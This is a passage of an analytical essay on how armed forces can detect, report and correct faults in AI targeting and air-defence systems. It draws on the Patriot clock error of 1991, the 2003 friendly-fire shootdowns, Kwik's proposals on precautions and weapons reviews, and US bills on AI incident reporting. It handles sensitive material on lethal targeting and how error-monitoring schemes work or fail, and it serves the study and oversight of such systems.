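A headquarters will want to monitor many kinds of target at once, which makes false alarms more likely. If it monitors 100 kinds, each with 10 errors expected in a normal month and an alarm set at 18 errors, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is about 76 percent. Raising the threshold to 24 reduces this chance to about 1 percent, and the test would still detect a tripled error rate 89 percent of the time. For rarer kinds of target, with one or two expected errors, the headquarters would be in the same position as a single platoon.

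### Campaigns that move faster than the reports

The harm done before detection is the errors per day multiplied by the delay in days. With the fault, the 20 platoons make one error a day between them. With full, pooled reporting, they would make about 9 errors before the headquarters reached a decision, and with 30 percent reporting they would make about 29. If each platoon watched only its own record, they would make about 177. In every case the decision rests on about nine known errors, and the rest happen while those nine accumulate. A third of all the errors would have occurred even without the fault.

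These figures assume that everyone learns of an error on the day it happens. Kulldorff and Silva point out that a patient may fall ill days or weeks after a vaccination, so analysts can't yet judge the most recent vaccinations. If the platoons needed ten days to find out what they had hit, a count on day 30 would cover only the first 20 days. With the alarm still at 18, the chance of detecting the fault would drop from 99 to 70 percent. The headquarters would do better to compare the reports only with strikes that someone has had time to assess.

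In a fast campaign, this delay matters more than the statistics. Wald's test needs the results of about 295 engagements on average. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to Defense One (2026), and at that pace 295 strikes take about seven hours. Nobody can establish what 295 strikes hit in that time. Even for the strike that hit the school in Minab, which drew worldwide attention, the first two stages of damage assessment reportedly took up to a week.

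Applying the invented error rates to the campaign's published totals gives a sense of scale. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports the total for 13 days, and O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports the total for a month.

| Time since the war began | Targets struck | Wrong strikes at 1% | Wrong strikes at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | More than 1,000 | 10 | 30 |
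| 13 days | About 6,000 | 60 | 180 |
| 1 month | 13,000 | 130 | 390 |

These aren't estimates of how many strikes went wrong, and the sources may not count targets in the same way. But if a fault had been present from the start, even an excellent reporting system could not have prevented the first day's 30 errors. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily cause "outsized problems" because software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

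Checking afterwards is still worthwhile. Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer, not whether a human or a machine makes the decision. In the table, about 7,000 strikes came after day 13. Bringing the error rate back to 1 percent that day would have prevented about 140 wrong strikes.

### Checking a sample before the attack

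A headquarters can avoid the delay by checking a random sample of recommendations before anyone acts on them. Suppose 3 percent of the targets on a list share one kind of error, such as an old military label on a building that civilians now use. If reviewers check 100 targets chosen at random, the probability that they find at least one such error is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. For a list of 1,000 targets, the probability rises to about 96 percent because reviewers never check the same target twice.

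One error found this way can lead reviewers to others. Once they know that one building still has an old label, they can search the whole list for records of the same age and find many of the other 29, without waiting for a report or for someone to be killed.

The sample is much less useful for measuring the error rate. If the true rate were the normal 1 percent, 100 checks would still find at least one error 63 percent of the time, so a single error doesn't show that anything has changed. If the headquarters raised the alarm only at four or more errors, it would get false alarms about 2 percent of the time but would detect the 3 percent rate only 35 percent of the time. To tell the two rates apart as reliably as in the platoon example, it would need about 295 checks on average, the same as the number of engagements needed there.

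Random checks are also likely to miss rare errors. If 100 checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. If only one target on a list of 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 100 has a one in ten chance of including it, and reviewers would have to check 950 targets to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A headquarters that cares most about schools and hospitals should therefore check every target near one, and use random checks to look for problems it hasn't thought of.

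All of this depends on reviewers recognising an error when they see it. If they catch 80 percent of the errors they review, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95 to 91 percent. If they consult the same outdated record that produced the error, the chance falls to zero, so each check needs fresh evidence.

The checks would take a modest amount of staff time in a planned campaign. If each takes an hour, 13 analysts could do 100 in an eight-hour shift. Central Command says that AI did the initial screening of data in the Iran campaign so that human analysts could concentrate on verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). If those analysts recorded their rejections, the headquarters would have many more results to count, but it would still need the random sample to look for errors that the analysts had accepted.

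Sampling works best for fixed targets that planners choose days ahead. When a drone crew has two minutes to decide about a moving car, reviewers have no list to sample from. They could check recordings of similar decisions the next day, but the strikes would already have happened.

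## From a recognised pattern to a correction

Once a headquarters suspects a pattern, it usually has to respond before anyone knows the cause. Its options range from sending a message to withdrawing the system from every unit, and it can start with one measure and move to another. The measures differ in who can order them and how quickly they take effect.

| Measure | Who can usually order it | How soon it can take effect |
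|---|---|---|
| Warn users | A headquarters, or the office that maintains the software | Hours, if the message tells users what to do |
| Restrict the system to certain places or tasks | A commander for one unit, a headquarters for all | Hours to days |
| Add a check before anyone acts on an output | A commander or a headquarters | Hours to days, or longer if staff need training |
| Suspend the system | A commander, a headquarters, or whoever controls permission to fire | Almost at once |
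| Repair the system | The developer, or the office that maintains the software | Days to months |
| Limit or withdraw legal approval | The authority that reviews weapons | Probably more than a month |

These times are approximate. A restriction is also only as effective as users' ability to follow it. Probasco and colleagues point out that a tool with one narrow job is easier to test and harder to misuse. By contrast, some chat assistants for officers are advertised as able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a drone. Users are likely to use such an assistant for tasks that nobody has tested. An order not to use it for targets near villages would depend on every officer remembering it, even when tired. Building the restriction into the software would be more reliable, but that is a repair and takes longer.

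The US Army's Patriot air defence system went through most of these measures over two wars. Patriot uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In both wars its software followed rules written by engineers, unlike many newer AI systems, which learn from examples. But batteries in different places ran the same software, so they could share the same fault.

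### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at it because a software fault made the radar search the wrong place. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the fault and shows that the Army had received evidence of it two weeks earlier.

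When Patriot's radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and searches only that area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time, which Patriot's clock counted in tenths of a second.

To use the count, the computer had to convert it into seconds. A tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as a third can't be written exactly in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it. This made each tick wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, so the error had grown to 0.34 seconds (3,600,000 × 0.000000095), enough time for a Scud to travel a long way.

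| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army had designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, move often, and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in one place and ran for days.

On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running the system for so long, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy and included a correction in a new version of the software, released on 16 February. They knew that Patriot would lose track of a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Since the shift grows steadily, this would happen after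 about 20 hours (8 × 50/20), but nobody used the Israeli data to work this out.

On 21 February the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that better software was on its way, but it didn't say how long was too long. Officials later said they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. By the time of the attack, the battery at Dhahran had run for more than 100 hours, so it must have last been restarted on or before the day of that message. The new software arrived on 26 February, the day after the soldiers died.

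Writing the correction had taken five days, and getting it to Dhahran took ten more because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport during a war. But any battery could have avoided the fault without the new software by regularly restarting its computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A battery that did this every eight hours would have been out of action for about 0.3 percent of the time, and the six batteries around Dhahran could have taken turns restarting.

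A restart would have allowed the battery to engage the Scud, though perhaps not to destroy it. Researchers have disputed how well Patriot worked against Scuds in 1991. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, declines to judge this in *Patriot Wars*.

The project office knew the cause and had a repair, which is more than most headquarters will have when they first suspect an AI fault. But it misjudged how soldiers used the system, which it could have learned by asking every battery how long its system had been running. Sending officers a notice that a model "may be less reliable in unusual conditions" would repeat the mistake, because they need to know which conditions and what to do when they meet them.

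### Two aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. Both crew members died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification rules covered the many such missiles available worldwide, rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a jet descending towards its base could match them.

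Several other safeguards failed at once. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have answered a coded radio signal from the battery, but it had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through another battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had learned in training to trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

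Some of these weaknesses were known before the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force said it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Hawley had warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but says the warning had no effect. He recalls an investigator telling him after the shootdowns that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The Army also acknowledged part of the problem in a briefing, saying that officers controlling Patriot had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had weakened (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*,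 2003).

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no missile at the predicted location, but the interceptor's own seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

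A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes the last step differently. It says that Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny". If Hawley is right, the new check was flawed because an order that sounded like preparation was in effect an order to fire. If the other report is right, the crew could have refused to fire but didn't. The first problem calls for a different procedure and the second for better training and displays. In either case, the safeguard that commanders had introduced during the war failed within two weeks.

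The Defense Science Board's task force judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, but identified three shortfalls: the IFF failures, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and a way of operating that didn't suit the war. Patriot crews had prepared for heavy missile attacks, where speed matters most. In 30 days they faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The task force reckoned that the roughly 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootdowns. Ruling out such a rate with 95 percent confidence would take about three million test runs without a mistake, so testing alone was unlikely to reveal an error this rare.

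The task force recommended fixing IFF, improving the links between systems and giving operators more control. According to Brookings, by about 2020 the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they typically still engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This rule would not necessarily have saved either aircraft, because Patriot had classified both as missiles. A restriction gives little protection if it relies on the faulty software's own labels. Similarly, an order to double-check every building that the target database lists as a school would have missed the school in Minab, which the database listed as a military site.

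Hawley credits the Army with some better changes, such as adding oversight to the decision to fire and teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. But he reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when the test departed from its script. He also argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. That argument bears on a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, which foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions, but Hawley argues that a person can be involved and still miss the error.

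### Acting on the broadest plausible explanation

Kwik proposes that commanders who know something is wrong but not why should act on the broadest plausible explanation until they have evidence for a narrower one. In his invented Drone case, four platoon commanders have read the platoons' reports, which show only that the drones are misidentifying local civilians.

| Commander | Response | Kwik's judgment |
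|---|---|---|
| A | Stops using the drones | Acceptable |
| B | Orders extra surveillance, and uses the drones only if no local civilians are in the area | Acceptable |
| C | Uses the drones only for defence, such as against an enemy counterattack with no local civilians present | Acceptable |
| D | Uses the drones after checking by eye that no local civilians are wearing distinctive clothing | Unacceptable |

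Commander D has guessed correctly, since the cause in Kwik's scenario is a clothing pattern. Kwik still considers D's response unreasonable because D couldn't have known the cause from the reports. If the trigger had been a farming tool that local people carry, D's drones would have kept killing them.

Taken literally, the rule could justify stopping almost anything, because the broadest explanation of any error is that the system doesn't work. Kwik's example suggests a more useful version, that a commander shouldn't assume an explanation narrower than what the reports have in common. Even this version depends on what the reports include. If every victim was a local civilian and every strike also happened at dusk, but no form had a field for the time, all four commanders would overlook the light as a possible cause.

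The acceptable responses also depend on the location. B's and C's responses both require areas without local civilians, so only A's may be acceptable in a crowded city.

Kwik thinks the officers should immediately suspend the Targeting Adviser, the invented chat program that gave worse answers to urgent requests, because they could not have found the cause quickly. If a technical team later found it, the army could tell officers to avoid abbreviations and words such as "faster", and put the program back into use. Kwik would prefer to retire the program and test it extensively, because a program that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or desperation, and a list of forbidden words would not help with those.

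The Patriot case shows that a broad response also has to work in practice. The standby order issued after the Tornado shootdown covered every kind of target, so it passes Kwik's test of breadth. It failed because it relied on an officer remembering which mode the batteries were in. Someone could have tested the order on one battery, with its launchers unloaded, to see what happened at the word "ready".

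Kwik links his rule to commanders' existing legal duty to take precautions to protect civilians from foreseeable harm. Once reports have made a risk foreseeable, carrying on as before would be unreasonable. In his view, this also applies to a commander whose own drones have never made a mistake. But a commander who never learned of the risk can't have intended the harm, which may protect them from criminal liability. This gives a cynical commander a reason not to ask for reports. Kwik assumes commanders act in good faith, but an army has to plan for those who don't, and it could make collecting the reports a duty in itself.

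### The cost of suspending a useful system

Kwik mentions only in a footnote that the right response may depend on how badly an operation needs the system. This deserves more attention, because an army can lose people if it suspends its use of a weapon.

After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley says the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". No one died as a result, because no more ballistic missiles came, but the commanders could not have been sure that none would. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth. A tenth missile might have killed many people, as one did at Dhahran. Similar restrictions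 were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017, 14 years later, so a headquarters that suspends a system should say at the start what evidence it would need to lift the suspension.

Suspending targeting software reduces errors only if the method staff would use instead has a lower error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software misidentifies 1 percent of targets normally and 3 percent with a fault, and that staff working without it misidentify 2 percent. If the headquarters thinks there is an even chance of a fault, the software's expected error rate is also 2 percent (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1). If it thinks a fault is more likely than that, it should expect suspension to reduce errors. If staff without the software misidentified only 1.5 percent, the same would be true for any chance of a fault above one in four.

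This calculation leaves out speed. Staff without the software would probably approve fewer targets, which means fewer mistakes but also fewer attacks on real threats. The calculation also assumes staff can still do the work by hand. If the software has let a headquarters do its targeting with a fraction of its former staff, a commander cannot replace the missing people quickly. An army that wants to be able to suspend its software has to keep some staff practised in working without it.

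Often the headquarters doesn't need to suspend all use of the software. If the reports concern buildings, it can keep using the software for ships and aircraft, though this is riskier if nobody knows whether the same part of the model handles buildings as well.

### Reopening legal approval

Suspending a system leaves its legal approval in place, so another commander could start using it again. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state that has joined the treaty to review whether international law would prohibit the use of new weapons, means and methods of warfare in some or all circumstances. Many reviews happen only once, just before a state adopts the weapon. Australia and Britain also review weapons they have modified.

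The systems in Kwik's two invented cases had not changed, so such a rule would not have triggered a new review. Kwik argues that new knowledge should be enough to reopen the approval. Under his proposal, every approval is provisional, reviewers keep collecting data after the weapon enters service instead of waiting for complaints, and any new restriction applies immediately. He would probably only restrict the Drone's approval by region, but thinks it would be reasonable to revoke the Targeting Adviser's.

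The idea has a precedent in a 2018 Belgian military procedure, cited by Kwik, under which new relevant information that arrives after a review leads to another evaluation.

| | Article 36 | US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Kwik's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law for states that have joined the treaty | Pentagon policy | Recommendation |
| What it covers | New weapons, means and methods of warfare; lawyers dispute whether decision-support software counts | Autonomy in weapon systems | AI weapons and decision-support systems |
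| What reopens approval | The text doesn't mention reviews after adoption | Substantial changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures | New knowledge, even if nothing has changed |

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, though Kwik sees growing agreement that all states have a basic duty to ensure that they can use their weapons lawfully. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to review some of these weapons before development and again before fielding. Its re-review clause is broader than most because it covers changes in the weapon's surroundings as well as in the weapon. Such a clause would have fit the Patriot case in 1991, when the Army took a system meant for a few hours' use in Europe and ran it for days in Saudi Arabia. It would not have helped in Kwik's Drone case,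 where the army had expected local clothing and tested for it.

The directive's effect is hard to judge. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a later official who said the process had started but the details were classified. The policy can also change quickly. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. Congress has put one related rule into law, which requires notification when the Pentagon waives the directive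 (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

In Kwik's reading, some of what he asks for is therefore already law, such as the commander's duty to act on a known risk. He acknowledges that the law does not yet require continuing reviews. One objection to them is that provisional approval lets an army field a weapon that may turn out to be unlawful. Kwik accepts that this tension will remain, but notes that many lawyers already read Article 36 as covering only the weapon's normal expected use at the time of the review. The other objection is expense, since somebody has to monitor the system for as long as it is in service. He suggests that states could reduce this burden by making manufacturers build monitoring into the system.

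### What the developer can see and repair

Developers need evidence of a failure to correct it, and in 1991 they had very little. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused to use portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. That fear was understandable under the threat of Scud attacks, but it meant that US batteries could not supply the data. Israeli commanders did use the recorders, and the project office learned about the range gate problem from their data.

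With a modern AI system, the data may exist but be secret. The supplier's access depends on its contract and its engineers' security clearances. At best, the engineers work inside the classified network and can open the image that the model misread. At worst, they get a one-sentence report that the software mistook a lorry for a rocket launcher at night. They could then stage an unclassified photograph of a lorry at night, but it may not reproduce a fault that depends on something nobody noticed, such as the angle in Kwik's Drone case. One compromise is for the military's engineers to run the failed cases on the secure network with the developer's test tools and send back only the results.

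The developer also needs to know how people use the system. Central Command worked with Maven's developer, Palantir, to change the system after the Minab strike, and this gives Palantir a chance to learn what officers wrongly expected the software to check. The Patriot office had the code and the Israeli data, but still made a mistake because it guessed at soldiers' habits.

Repairing a learned model is harder than repairing Patriot's clock. GAO could verify the Army's correction by redoing the calculations for longer running times. A neural network has no single wrong line for an engineer to correct, so developers usually retrain it with new examples, which can change its answers on images unrelated to the fault. If retraining cuts the number of errors on 1,000 test images from 30 to 15, the new model may have fixed 25 of the old errors and made 10 new ones (30 − 25 + 10 = 15), and all 10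 could be on pictures of ambulances. Developers therefore have to compare the two models image by image as well as by their totals.

Testing the new model only on the incidents that revealed the fault isn't enough either. If a headquarters has 18 known misidentifications of people in patterned clothing and the new model gets all 18 right, its true error rate for such people could still be as high as 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 examples without a mistake. If the developer used the 18 images for retraining, getting them right isn't evidence that the fault is fixed, because the model may have memorised them.

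The examples should also come from different places, because a repair that works where the fault appeared could fail, or cause a new fault, elsewhere. Probasco and colleagues note that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston won't necessarily work in Germany or Russia. Even a sound repair can expose a second fault that the first had hidden, as the Navy found with the Mark 14 torpedo.

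Some models keep learning while in use, which can help against an enemy who keeps changing tactics. But a model that has changed since its last test may no longer behave as it did in testing. Kwik thinks some commentators exaggerate this danger, since small adjustments rarely transform a model. Freezing the model makes it more predictable but slower to adapt.

A cautious way to introduce a repair is to run the new version alongside the old one for a few days, without letting anyone act on the new version's output, while analysts study the cases where the two disagree. The restriction on the old version can stay in place during this trial. In an emergency, the headquarters may have to shorten the trial, but it can still give the new version to a few units first and keep a copy of the old one in case the repair makes things worse.

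The Pentagon is trying to produce software faster. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on developing software with AI took effect on 8 September 2026. But in 1991 delivering the correction took twice as long as writing it, and each of the six wartime updates put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two. Networks have made delivery much quicker for units connected to them, but in 2003 the battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment and lacked codes it should have had. A headquarters therefore needs a list of the units that have installed a repair, and should keep the restriction on every other unit until it has installed the repair too.

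## Designs for a military reporting system

A headquarters that has traced one fault, restricted the software and checked which units have installed the repair will probably have to repeat these steps for the next fault. It can improvise each time or set up a permanent reporting system. Its designers have to decide whether reports are mandatory, whether they go through the chain of command, what counts as an incident, who may read the reports, and who has to answer them.

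### The American proposals

In late 2023 the Pentagon published a toolkit for responsible AI, with about 70 aids for people who build or buy AI for the armed forces. One was an AI Incident Repository, a collection of failures that developers could learn from. It was still in development, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong*, and in the meantime the toolkit linked to a public database of AI accidents, such as self-driving cars hitting pedestrians. The repository may have opened since, but no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

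The most developed proposal is Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would create one programme for the whole defence department to collect and analyse reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The official in charge would look for recurring failures and issue alerts, and the programme would have to provide timely access to logs and model information. According to LawAI, the previous year's defence act covered other parts of AI oversight, including a framework for assessing models.

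Section 1501 had not become law by 3 December 2026. The House rejected the terms for debating the bill on 30 June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026) but passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On 14 July, the Senate fell short of the votes needed to begin debating its own bill. In December, the Senate majority leader began work on a combined spending bill that might include the defence act, while senators still disagreed about money for the Iran war (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). Lawmakers can change or drop Section 1501 at any of these stages. Democrats take over both chambers in January (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026), and any bill that has not passed by then lapses.

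Senators Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff each introduced a bill proposing a reporting system. Kelly's is the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Schiff's is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which went to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June.

| Choice | House draft | Kelly's bill | Schiff's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must people report? | Yes, promptly | Yes | The bill creates a repository but states no general duty to report to it |
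| Who receives reports? | An official the defence secretary chooses | The bill names no office | The Pentagon's director of operational testing |
| Do near misses count? | Yes | Yes | The bill doesn't mention them |
| What does Congress see? | A yearly report from 2027 to 2031, unclassified with an optional secret annex | A classified briefing at least twice a year | A report twice a year that includes incidents with civilian casualties |
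| Who has to act? | The official, who must demand a corrective plan in the most serious cases | The defence secretary, who must have trends analysed and findings shared | The defence secretary, who must set up procedures for investigation and correction |

### Mandatory and voluntary reports

An army can enforce a duty to report only if someone else could discover that a report is missing. This is possible when a strike has killed people, because relatives or journalists may draw attention to the deaths. The duty is rarely enforceable when an officer has rejected a bad AI recommendation, since the officer may be the only person who knows it was bad.

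The House draft would require people to report both kinds of event promptly. Suppose an officer rejects a wrong target on Monday, has no time to write it up, and realises on Friday that a colleague has seen the same mistake. Reporting it then would mean admitting to a four-day delay, so the officer would be safer saying nothing, and headquarters would lose the second of two matching reports. Wiley's lawyers also find it unclear who would have to report.

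If someone makes a report in good faith, the House draft would bar the Pentagon from punishing them "on the basis of that report alone". Unlike the FAA's waiver for pilots, the draft would not protect an officer whose mistake came to light through another witness. Wiley warns that the wording may protect contractors less than they had hoped.

Schiff's bill would allow anonymous complaints in some cases and confidential reports in most. Confidentiality would not cover "significant misconduct", including violations of law. This exception keeps people from using the channel to hide war crimes, but officers could not be sure whether a lawyer would judge a deadly strike to be significant misconduct.

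Congress is also considering a voluntary system for civilian AI. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have the government's standards institute collect reports of AI flaws from anyone willing to send them. In a voluntary military system, units would not have to file reports when they had no flaws to list, but a lack of reports from a unit could mean either that its software works or that its officers are too busy to report.

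An army could combine the two approaches by requiring reports of strikes that harmed the wrong people, making reports of near misses voluntary, and giving both the same protection. It could then enforce the requirement, and officers would have a reason to report errors that only they know about.

*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* suggests that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the Pentagon if mandatory reporting makes every weakness a reportable vulnerability. This could delay the early testing in which soldiers find faults before a war. The draft could reduce the problem by exempting faults that a developer finds and fixes in a trial, as long as no unit is using the model in operations. A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, has its own definition of an incident for companies that supply the department with the most advanced models.

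### Inside or outside the chain of command

Reports that go through commanders reach people who can act on them. A brigade commander can ground a drone within the hour, whereas an independent office in Washington may not know that the brigade has the drone. But a commander who ordered the pace at which officers approved targets, or who wants to keep a useful weapon, may be reluctant to act on a report.

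The House draft lets the defence secretary choose which official receives the incident reports. Section 1512 of the same draft requires the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to build a process that can put new AI systems on the department's platforms within 30 days of their public release. If the secretary chose that officer, the same person would judge complaints about models they were under pressure to deploy quickly. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had a similar conflict of interest when crews complained about its torpedo.

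Schiff's bill avoids this by giving the repository to the director of operational testing, whose office evaluates weapons but doesn't develop them. But the office doesn't command anyone, so it could find a fault and still have to persuade a headquarters to restrict the software.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has proposed a role much closer to the operators. Units would have a responsible-AI officer, modelled on their existing safety officers. Such an officer could learn what the software's developers had tested, help colleagues describe an odd output, and attach the version number and log. The officer could also call counterparts in other units and make sure a warning from headquarters reached the night shift.

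Responsible-AI officers would help most with small doubts that nobody considers worth a formal report. An officer who thinks the software mislabelled a depot can mention it in conversation, and the responsible-AI officer may have heard the same thing twice that week. But with 100,000 Maven users and one responsible-AI officer for every 200, the Pentagon would need 500 of them. If they did the job on top of another one, it would probably suffer whenever their units were busiest.

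A responsible-AI officer who depends on the unit's commander for promotion may also be reluctant to embarrass that commander. One answer is to let the officer send a copy of each report straight to an office outside the unit. The commander would still see each report and could add comments, but couldn't block it.

Britain has a similar post at a higher level. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires the main defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. An officer that senior can change policy but is unlikely to hear when one targeting cell sees a strange label. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they don't create a channel for telling other members about these problems.

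The Pentagon built institutions to study civilian harm from any cause. Its 2022 action plan called for standard reports and a shared data system, and Instruction 3000.17 made civilian-harm work part of department policy in December 2023. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was supposed to study the evidence and share the lessons. In early 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the centre and the policy office behind the plan. It also cut almost all of Central Command's civilian-harm team.

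Congress had written the centre into law in 2022, as section 184 of title 10 of the US Code, so the Pentagon can't lawfully abolish it on its own. But a centre with hardly any staff can't compare many strikes. Kelly's bill would require a new Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office within the defence secretary's office, with a senior official in charge and regular reports to Congress.

A programme for AI incidents would not replace civilian-harm staff. Its official could notice that a model often labels farm buildings as depots, but somebody else would have to find out which of the buildings had been farms. Civilian-harm staff also deal with allegations from outside the armed forces, whereas the protected channel in the House draft is open only to service members, civilian employees and contractors. In Kwik's Targeting Adviser case, the non-governmental organisation that noticed the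 errors could not have used this channel to report them.

### What counts as an incident

The House draft counts an event as an incident if an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or seriously reduces performance. It also counts system behavior that "could have resulted in significant unintended" harm. If the software marked an ambulance depot for attack and an officer rejected the target, the event would therefore qualify. Kelly's bill is more explicit and covers targets selected against the commander's intent "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".

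The Minab school strike is a harder case. The outdated record was older than Maven, though some staff reportedly expected Maven to detect it. A lawyer could argue that there was no AI incident because the AI system caused nothing. The House draft's definition of a vulnerability fits better because it includes a "systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component, and the target database could be such a component. Kelly's bill covers failures between people and machines if they affect an operator's control. But the staff at Central Command had control of the software and had misunderstood what it checked.

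A simpler rule would require officers to report any wrong target if an AI system's output contributed to the decision, whatever the suspected cause. Officers usually won't know what went wrong, but they could still apply this rule. When almost all targeting runs through one platform, the rule would cover nearly every wrong strike, and critics would reasonably ask who would read all the reports.

The answer depends on the numbers. Suppose a fault makes the software recommend 30 wrong targets a day across a large command. Officers reject 24 of them and approve six, and the command learns within a day that one of the six strikes killed civilians. (These numbers are invented.)

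| What officers must report | Reports of the fault per day | Time to collect nine reports |
|---|---|---|
| Known civilian deaths | 1 | 9 days |
| Known deaths and rejected errors | 25 | About 9 hours |
| Known deaths and rejected errors, if officers report only 30 percent of either | 7.5 | A little over a day |

If each report took ten minutes, 25 reports would take about four hours of staff time a day across the whole command. That burden is real but small compared with six wrong strikes a day. The larger problem is that the 24 errors would be hard to find if officers also rejected 200 recommendations a day for other reasons. When an officer rejects a recommendation, the software could offer a few reasons to choose from, such as "wrong identity", "target moved" or "no aircraft available", and ask for more detail only if the officer chooses "wrong identity".

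Low thresholds also produce more duplicate reports. If the database keeps every report and links it to both the event it describes and the suspected fault, nobody has to decide in advance whether repeated failures are one incident or several. An analyst can then count events to estimate how often the software fails, and count faults to decide what the engineers should fix.

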